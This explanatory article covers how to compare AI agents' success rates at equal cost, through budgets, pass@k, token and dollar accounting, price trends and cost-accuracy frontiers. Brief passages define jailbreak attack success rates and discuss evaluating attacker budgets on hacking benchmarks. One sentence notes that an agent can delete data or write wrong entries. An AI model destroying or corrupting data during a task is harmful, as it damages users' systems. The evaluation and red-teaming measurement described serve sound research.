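# Comparing AI success rates at equal cost: budgets, frontiers and attacker resources

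## Why is a success rate hard to interpret without its cost?

The success rate of an AI system is the share of its attempts at a task, or a set of tasks, that succeed. Developers quote success rates when they release a model, companies use them to choose between products, and government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. But the same system usually succeeds more often with three hours to work than with 45 minutes, and more often with a hundred tries than with one. Extra time and tries cost money, so two success rates are hard to compare unless the reader knows what each one cost to obtain. The usual remedy is to compare the systems at equal cost.

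### Tokens, attempts and budgets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. Each token requires many arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOPs, which are the basic unit of computation. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

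A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In each turn of the loop, the model reads the task and a record of everything so far, then writes a response that may contain a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record. Because the model rereads this growing record every turn, the token count climbs quickly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model uses on a typical single-round coding question.

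An attempt, also called a "run" or "trajectory", is one independent try at a task by a model or agent, from the start to success or cut-off. Evaluators need a cut-off because an agent that makes no progress can run up costs indefinitely. They may limit the number of turns, the time, the money spent or the number of tokens used (a token budget). The developers of SWE-Agent, an early programming agent, set a limit of $4 per attempt, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Agents That Matter*. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main benchmarks, counting everything that the model read and wrote. An attempt may cost much less than its limit allows because it can stop early, which is why *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*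 (2026) gives actual token use and dollar cost next to each score.

When an agent fails a task under a budget limit, it may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of budget. On *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents write data for improving other models, one agent scored 0.184 with a limit of 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The longer limit left time to try draft tasks on the target model and adjust their difficulty. But an agent that reaches its limit might still have failed with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

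### Why repeated attempts give different results

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

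In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and receiving 80 different answers. All of the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. Servers process requests from many users in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. A tiny difference in the sum can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model chooses.

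In an agent, one different token can produce a different command, whose result affects every later turn. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in all. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the gap. A reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise. The same randomness makes retrying worthwhile, because an agent that fails a task may solve it on the next attempt with nothing changed.

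### Success rate, attack success rate and pass@k

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt. An evaluator who runs n attempts and counts c successes estimates p as c/n. For a benchmark, the evaluator averages these estimates over the tasks.

Security researchers use a related measure, the attack success rate, for attacks such as jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It is the share of harmful requests or targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. The budget belongs in the definition because the rate counts the goals an attacker achieves, not individual tries, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper examines a published comparison in which one method was allowed one response per request and the other 392. If each try at a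 request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

That calculation is an instance of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

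The formula applies to one task at a time. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred independent attempts make success practically certain on the first two problems, but only 39% likely on the third. For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for each task. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too high a figure. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If p were 0.344 on every task, five attempts would solve 88% of them. The agent actually solved 52.9% in five attempts, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

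Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for each task from more than k attempts. They generate n attempts (200 in their case), count the c that succeed, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt fails. The n attempts must be separate draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for one program, which treats many tests of one attempt as many attempts.

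### Two agents at the same price

Agent A succeeds 20% of the time and costs $10 an attempt. Agent B succeeds 5% of the time and costs $0.50 an attempt. A's success rate is four times B's, but $10 buys only one attempt from A and 20 from B. The chance that B succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Its chance of at least one success passes 20% on the fifth attempt, after $2.50 of spending.

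This result holds only if the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success. Both conditions often fail. For example, B might average 5% on a benchmark because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case further attempts add nothing.

A user or attacker needs a verifier, such as a test suite or a working exploit, to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. A programmer with good tests can run all 20 of B's programs and keep the one that passes, but a client who picks at random from 20 conflicting legal opinions has the same 5% chance of being right as with a single opinion. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on an improved version of Codex. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose the answer, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample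 with the highest average log-probability per token.

### Why counting attempts does not equalise cost

Comparing systems at the same k can be unfair, because it equalizes the number of attempts but not the tokens each attempt uses, which may be a thousand or fifty million. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work.

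Attempts at the same task also differ in cost. Bai and colleagues found that total tokens varied by up to thirtyfold between runs on one task, although for a given model the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Some models also consistently use more tokens than others. On the same set of tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The user doesn't save money when the agent fails, either. Kimi-K2 used roughly 2 million more tokens on the tasks that all eight models failed than on the tasks that all eight solved.

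A model can use more tokens than another and still score lower. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for analog circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 0.7483 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.4779 with 34.5 million. The scores alone would not show that GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens.

### The success-budget curve

A success rate at one budget is a single point on the success-budget curve, which plots the success rate against the budget allowed. A comparison can use this curve instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues construct it by giving every attempt a high limit and recording how many tokens the attempt had used when it first reached its final score. On a pass-or-fail task, the height of the curve at budget t is the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens. Suppose three out of ten attempts succeed, after 400,000,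 2 million and 9 million tokens. The curve is then at 10% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 20% for 5 million and 30% for 10 million. One set of long attempts gives the success rate at every budget below the limit, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. An agent that knows it has little budget left may well work differently.

The budget can equally be in dollars. For the two agents above, and with a verifier available, the curves contain these points:

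| Money available per task | Agent A, independent attempts | Agent B, independent attempts | Agent B, if it always solves the same 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0% | 23% | 5% |
| $10 | 20% | 64% | 5% |
| $20 | 36% | 87% | 5% |
| $50 | 67% | 99% | 5% |

If B's attempts are independent, B is the better choice at every budget in the table. If B always solves the same tasks, its curve is flat and A's curve crosses it, so the better agent depends on the budget. The original figures, 20% and 5%, are consistent with both cases.

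Real curves vary in shape too. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with the dollar budget per task. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. If a curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, AISI treats the reported score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

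### Who needs the comparison

Companies that buy AI want to know what a given quality of work will cost in dollars at current prices, and substitutes such as model size can mislead them, as Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) records cost alongside accuracy. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, it found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 27% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 30%, at about five times the cost. Whether three more tasks in a hundred are worth that price depends on the buyer's business. Many buyers also need an agent that is right every time, and a high pass@k doesn't show that it is. One agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five.

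Researchers who compare methods want to know what caused an improvement. A new scaffold may score higher because its design is better or merely because it calls the model more often, and only a comparison at equal cost can separate these explanations. Dollars are a less suitable measure of cost for this purpose, because prices fall over time and some developers can run models more cheaply than others.

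Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know what an attacker could achieve, which depends partly on the attacker's budget. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets about misuse by people with few resources. A low success rate is not reassuring if attempts are cheap. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives the example of a 5% success rate, which means something very different at $0.10 an attempt than at $100. Even a rate of zero should be reported with its cost, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 worth of tokens is much stronger evidence of a limit than one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

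## What should count as cost, and how quickly do prices change?

An evaluator can measure the cost of a result in attempts, model calls, tokens, FLOPs, dollars or hours, and two systems that are equal in one unit may differ widely in another. *PoTRE* (2026) compares a system that uses Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, with an earlier system that uses the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. On one benchmark, the Flash system used 709 million tokens and the Pro system used an estimated 244 million. The Flash system still cost less, $2,056 against an estimated $2,647, because its tokens were cheaper.

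### What each unit captures and hides

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the system may try | The length and price of each try | Anyone who runs the system |
| Model calls | The number of requests to a model | How much the model reads and writes per request | Whoever runs the scaffold, and the model's provider |
| Tokens | The amount of text read and written | The size of the model and the price of each type of token | The customer, from the provider's usage records |
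| FLOPs | The arithmetic that the hardware performs | Memory, traffic between chips, and price | The developer, or anyone if the model's parameters are public |
| Dollars | Total spending on models, tools and people | The provider's profit or loss, and changes in price | The buyer, for their own bill |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | How many machines work at once | Anyone who runs the system |

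Attempts and model calls are easy to count but vary greatly in size. An agent's first call to its model may contain a few thousand tokens and its fiftieth a hundred thousand, as the record of its work grows. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) explains that tools also make calls longer, because the scaffold has to include a description of each tool in the text that the model reads. Calls are still a natural unit where a provider limits the number of requests. Jailbreak researchers disagree about whether to give attacks equal calls or equal FLOPs.

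Tokens follow the amount of work more closely, but a token is not a standard quantity. Developers split text differently, so the same page may come to 500 tokens for one model and 600 for another. Usage records also differ, especially for reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI includes them in the output count, while Google reports them separately for Gemini, according to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026). Both companies charge for them at the output rate, so counting only Gemini's reported output tokens misses part of the bill. In the records from *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a physics benchmark, when a model used tools, its reasoning and output counts covered only the final round, and whatever it wrote in earlier rounds appeared as input.

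Elapsed time matters to anyone with a deadline, but ten attempts that run side by side take about as long as one and cost ten times as much. The same attempt can also take longer on a busy server. None of the six units measures damage, and Liu and Li point out that an agent can delete data or write wrong entries while using very few tokens.

### How to estimate FLOPs

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices, and the numbers in them are the model's parameters. To process a token, the model turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies this list by one matrix after another. Multiplying by a matrix with m rows and n columns gives m results. Each result is a sum of n products, which takes n multiplications and about n additions. The whole step therefore takes about 2mn FLOPs, or about two per parameter, since the matrix contains mn parameters.

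Adding up all the matrices gives about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. Engineers call one run of the text through the model a forward pass. For T tokens, the forward pass takes

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × T.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters processes 1 million tokens during an attempt. The estimate is 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^6, or 1.4 × 10^17 FLOPs. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOPs a second would need 140 seconds at full speed, but longer in practice, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

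The formula omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. In the standard design, a token with n tokens before it needs about 2dn FLOPs per layer for the comparisons and another 2dn to combine the results, where d is the width of the layer. A model with L layers performs an extra 4Ldn FLOPs for that token. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers of width 8,192, attention adds about 2% after 1,000 tokens. After 100,000 tokens it adds 2.6 × 10^11 FLOPs, nearly twice the 1.4 × 10^11 that the formula gives. The formula is accurate enough for short questions and answers, but it can leave out most of the computation in an agent's long attempt.

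Rereading creates the opposite error. An agent's bill may list the same text 50 times, but a server can store (cache) its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them on the next turn. T should therefore count the tokens that the model actually processes.

Mixture-of-experts models need another correction. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token needs about 80 billion FLOPs per token. Using all 600 billion in the formula gives 1.2 trillion, which is 15 times too high. The cost falls by less than the FLOPs do, because the server must still hold all the parameters in memory. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) add in *The Price of Progress* that selecting experts, balancing the load among them and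 moving data between chips make these models less efficient at small scale.

Outsiders cannot make the calculation for closed models. Customers can read T from their usage records, but developers generally keep N and the share of active parameters secret. Customers can't work out N from the price either, because the price includes a profit margin of unknown size.

Even a correct FLOP count can be a poor guide to what the hardware can deliver. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents, measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But a FLOP count from 2024 still means the same thing in 2026, so FLOPs are useful for comparing two methods on the same open model.

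### How to build a dollar cost

Providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes, including its reasoning (output). Many providers charge one price to store input in a cache and a much lower price to read it again. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by its price, plus the cost of tools and grading.

An agent that takes 50 turns might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions. In each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and the scaffold adds 1,000 tokens of results, so the record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. The model rereads the whole record every turn, so it reads 108,000 tokens in the last turn and 2.95 million over the whole attempt. It writes 50,000.

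*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists recent standard prices. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 for storing input in the cache, $1 for reading it from the cache and $50 for output. Without a cache, the attempt would cost $32 in total, with $29.50 for input and $2.50 for output. With a cache, the provider charges the storage price once for each of the 108,000 different input tokens and the lower reading price for the other 2.84 million. The table shows the result for three models, assuming they all use the same number of tokens.

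| Type of token | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored in the cache | 108,000 | $1.35 | $0.27 | $0.03 |
| Input read again from the cache | 2,842,000 | $2.84 | $0.28 | $0.06 |
| Output, including reasoning | 50,000 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.06 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | $6.69 | $1.05 | $0.14 |

Caching reduces the cost on Astra by almost 80%. Output makes up less than 2% of the tokens but 37% of the cost, so the total token count is not enough to work out the cost. The cost ratio between two models also depends on the mix of tokens. Astra is five times as expensive as Sonnet 5.5 for output and ten times as expensive for cache reads, which makes it about 6.3 times as expensive for this attempt. Real agents can depend on the cache even more heavily. Liu and Li cite TraceLab, an analysis of agent workloads in which stored text accounted for about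 59.5% of the estimated cost.

Tools and grading make up a larger share of the total cost for cheap models. Suppose the same attempt also needs $0.20 of web searches, $0.10 of rented computer time and $0.30 for another model to check the answer. The extra $0.60 is 8% of the total on Astra but about 80% on Luna. Astra is 46 times as expensive as Luna when only tokens are counted, but about ten times as expensive when these other costs are included.

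The cost of using a system includes grading if the user has to run tests to find out which attempt worked. A buyer can leave out grading that researchers do only to calculate a benchmark score, because that is a cost of the research.

### Why list prices mislead

A list price is the published price of a million tokens, and it doesn't account for how many tokens a model will use. A model priced at $2 per million output tokens costs 20% more than one priced at $10 if it writes six times as many tokens.

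Such reversals are common. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, a Stanford-led paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on tasks that included competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and compared the models in pairs. In the first version, which covered nine tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of comparisons, so choosing by list price would have failed about one time in five. The revised version covers 12 tasks, including work by agents, and gives 32%. The largest difference was 28-fold. One example of a reversal is Gemini 3 Flash, whose list price is 80% below that of GPT-5.4. The share of reversals depends on which models and tasks the researchers choose, as the change between the two versions shows.

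Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often have low prices per token. But Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. The extra tokens sometimes made them more expensive per question.

The same model can also cost different amounts at different settings. Many reasoning models let the user choose an effort level, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that all effort levels of a GPT-5.6 model share one list price. Higher effort usually uses more tokens, but not always. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high effort. A thousand calls cost $2.81 at medium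 and $1.91 at high.

Buyers don't always pay the list price. Providers give discounts for requests that can wait and for large contracts, and some charge more per token when the input is very long. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, describes a model that had three prices on its release day: its developer's launch discount, the standard price recorded by an intermediary, and the prices of resellers. Two evaluators could have run the same model that day and correctly reported different costs.

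### How quickly does the same result get cheaper?

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from about 7% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mostly because analysts hold different things fixed.

The price of an existing model changes slowly. Zhu followed individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their list prices fell by about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and found a fall of 14% a year. When the paper weighted models by usage, the average price rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models had ended their introductory offers. Most of a customer's savings therefore come from switching to a newer model that does the same work for less.

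To measure those savings, economists use a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and tracks the price of constant quality over time. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, although other reasonable treatments of the errors in the scale gave falls of 29% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* controlled for capability, speed and several other features, weighted models by use, and found that prices fell by 71% a year.

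Both indexes measure the price of a token, so they don't reflect changes in the number of tokens a task needs. The alternative is to fix a benchmark score and find the lowest cost of reaching it, which the evaluation organisation METR (2026) calls expenditure at fixed score. On a success-budget curve, this is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches the target score. It is undefined for a model that never reaches the target.

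Gundlach and colleagues took this approach with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices then available, which gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × (time),

in which β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a given score. Their main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9.

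The paper summarises its results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in prices per year. The evidence for programming is much weaker than for science and mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points and its interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall. The estimates also depend on the choice of models. Including every model lowered them to 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond and 7.0-fold for AIME.

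Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found a faster decline. He calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a range from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates of the rate of decline will therefore be higher if they are based mainly on recent records than if they are based on old achievements.

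In another example from Roodman and Bye, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question at the end of January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, is far from typical of their data.

Epoch AI had estimated earlier, in 2025, that prices were falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to the difference in method. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for newer reasoning models using many more tokens. Its data also covered the first years of commercial language models, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included far fewer models per benchmark.

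Another measure is the "cost-of-pass" of Erol and colleagues, which is the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer. As Gundlach and colleagues report, it fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024. Here is what each rate would do to a result that costs $1,000 today:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in one year | Cost after one year |
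|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, individual models | The model | 7% | $930 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Capability, price per token | 40% | $600 |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | One correct answer | 3.23-fold | $310 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, hedonic index | Capability and other features, price per token | 71% | $290 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | $100 to $200 |
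| Roodman | Benchmark score | 13-fold | $77 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | One correct answer | 24.5-fold | $41 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmark score, price per token | 9- to 900-fold | $1 to $111 |

The rows based on price per token show how the cost of a whole result changed only if the newer model needs as many tokens as the old one. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman are more useful for measuring that cost, and they are closer to each other than they look. Both studies found faster declines in mathematics than elsewhere, and the 13-fold figure lies inside the wide confidence interval for AIME.

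Zhu disagrees more seriously. He also studied the price of completing a task, but could not establish that it fell after adjusting for quality. However, his data had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, which he applied to all earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu accepts that his data cannot test Epoch AI's result, so his finding is better read as inconclusive than as a sign that prices were stable.

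His monthly figures are a better reason for caution. Half of the fall in his hedonic index came in February and September 2025, when important new models appeared, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. An annual average may therefore be badly wrong over six months.

Part of the long-run price decline comes from better hardware. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a larger part of the decline over 2024 and 2025 to better algorithms. They looked at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and found that prices still fell about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

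### Why the newest capabilities can still cost more

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that progress in AI agents depends partly on rapidly growing spending. He started from METR's measurements of agents' 50% time horizons, which have grown exponentially for years. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes half the time. Ord calculated an agent's cost per hour of human work by dividing the cost of a task at the time horizon by the length of that horizon.

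Ord could not answer this question from METR's total spending, because METR looks for each model's best performance and keeps spending until performance stops improving, often well beyond that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against cost for several agents. On each curve he found the "sweet spot", where the agent's cost per hour of human work is lowest. That cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

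Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best agents is probably rising exponentially, and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

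Ord calls the evidence moderate, and it seems no stronger than that. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, so he infers the rise over time from the link between horizon and cost. METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an earlier model, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower.

Gundlach and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the cost of record performance, though on benchmarks instead of time horizons. They followed the best-scoring model at each date on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and found that the cost of running it rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Their samples are small, with five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. When they held the cost of the run fixed on GPQA Diamond, performance among cost-efficient models improved only about half as fast.

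These findings are compatible with falling prices because they concern the cost of the record score, while the falling prices are for a fixed score. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a benchmark this year at a cost of $1,000. Next year a new model reaches 60% for $100, and the record rises to 75% at a cost of $5,000. The cost of a fixed score has fallen tenfold, while the cost of the record has risen fivefold. The cost of the record rises whenever the computation needed to set it grows faster than computation gets cheaper.

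Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden of high costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. At the rates above, a job that an agent can do today for ten times what a buyer would accept would become affordable in roughly 11 months with a 13-fold annual price decline, or roughly 17 months with a 5-fold decline. Ord's argument therefore supports a delay between when a capability becomes possible and when it becomes affordable. That delay will grow if the cost of each new record keeps rising faster than prices fall.

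### What to record so that costs can be recalculated

Because prices change and accounting rules differ, a dollar total is of little use after a year unless the evaluator also publishes the details behind it. The essential ones are the number and price of tokens of each type, the exact model version, and the date. The evaluator should count new input, input stored in the cache, input read from the cache, and output separately, and say whether output includes reasoning. The evaluator should also report the effort setting, any discounts, and separate costs for tools and grading.

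Gundlach and colleagues had to leave out benchmark runs whose reports did not specify the model version. They also had to use current prices for cached tokens, which make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, because they found no historical ones. When a usage record is missing, the evaluator should say so instead of counting the attempt as free. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which compared models on legal documents, had costs for 359 of 360 attempts in one of its tests and reported the sum as a known subtotal.

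Readers can use a complete record to recalculate the cost when prices change. For example, they could work out from the table that if the price of reading from Astra's cache halved, the 50-turn attempt above would cost $5.27 instead of $6.69. They couldn't do this from a record of "3 million tokens, $6.69", which doesn't show how many of the tokens were read from the cache. To find the cost of the same task on another model, someone would have to run the task on that model, because it would probably use a different number of tokens.

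## How are agents compared on cost and accuracy together?

The more accurate of two agents usually costs more, so the right choice depends on what a correct result is worth to the buyer. If one agent is both cheaper and more accurate, the buyer can rule out the other. Researchers look for agents that can be ruled out this way by plotting them all on a chart, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

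### Dominance, the frontier and mixtures

One agent dominates another if it costs no more, is at least as accurate, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the agents that no other agent dominates. If there are no ties, the frontier always includes the cheapest agent, however inaccurate, and the most accurate agent, however expensive.

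Suppose there are three new agents. A solves 40% of tasks at $1 a task, B solves 70% at $5, and C solves 50% at $4. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. But C is a poor choice for anyone with many tasks. Sending a random quarter of the tasks to A and the rest to B would cost the same on average (0.25 × $1 + 0.75 × $5 = $4) and solve more of them (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 70% = 62.5%). A buyer satisfied with C's 50% could send a random third of the tasks to B and the rest to A, and pay an average of $2.33 a task.

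If the buyer sends a share q of the tasks to B, then

cost = (1 − q) × $1 + q × $5 and accuracy = (1 − q) × 40% + q × 70%.

As q rises from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight line from A to B, and C lies below that line. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Its upper edge shows the best accuracy any mixture can reach at each cost. Many researchers draw the frontier along this edge, which removes agents like C. Some also include the point at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a buyer can always run no agent. An agent that solved 10% of tasks at $0.50 would then fall below the frontier too, since giving half the tasks to A and leaving the rest undone solves 20% at the same cost.

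The mixture works only on average, because each task still costs $1 or $5. A buyer who can never spend more than $4 on a task cannot use B, so C becomes useful again.

A buyer with a verifier can do better than choosing at random by trying A first and calling B only when A fails. This strategy costs $1 + 0.6 × $5 = $4 on average, assuming B costs no more on the tasks A fails. It solves every task that either agent would have solved, which is at least 70% of tasks.

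### Simple baselines against elaborate agents

Comparing agents this way largely began with *AI Agents That Matter*, in which Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published programming agents in 2024. The papers that introduced these agents had not reported cost as a main result. The benchmark was HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems. The version they used includes example tests with every problem and scores solutions on separate tests. All three agents run their code on the example tests, but they respond differently to failures. LDB debugs the program step by step, Reflexion writes a critique of the failed attempt before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

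Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and with three simple strategies. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts, so that later ones differ more from earlier ones. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and, if the tests keep failing, moves to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4. The researchers ran each agent five times, and the table gives average results for most of the agents, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets.

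| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
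| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
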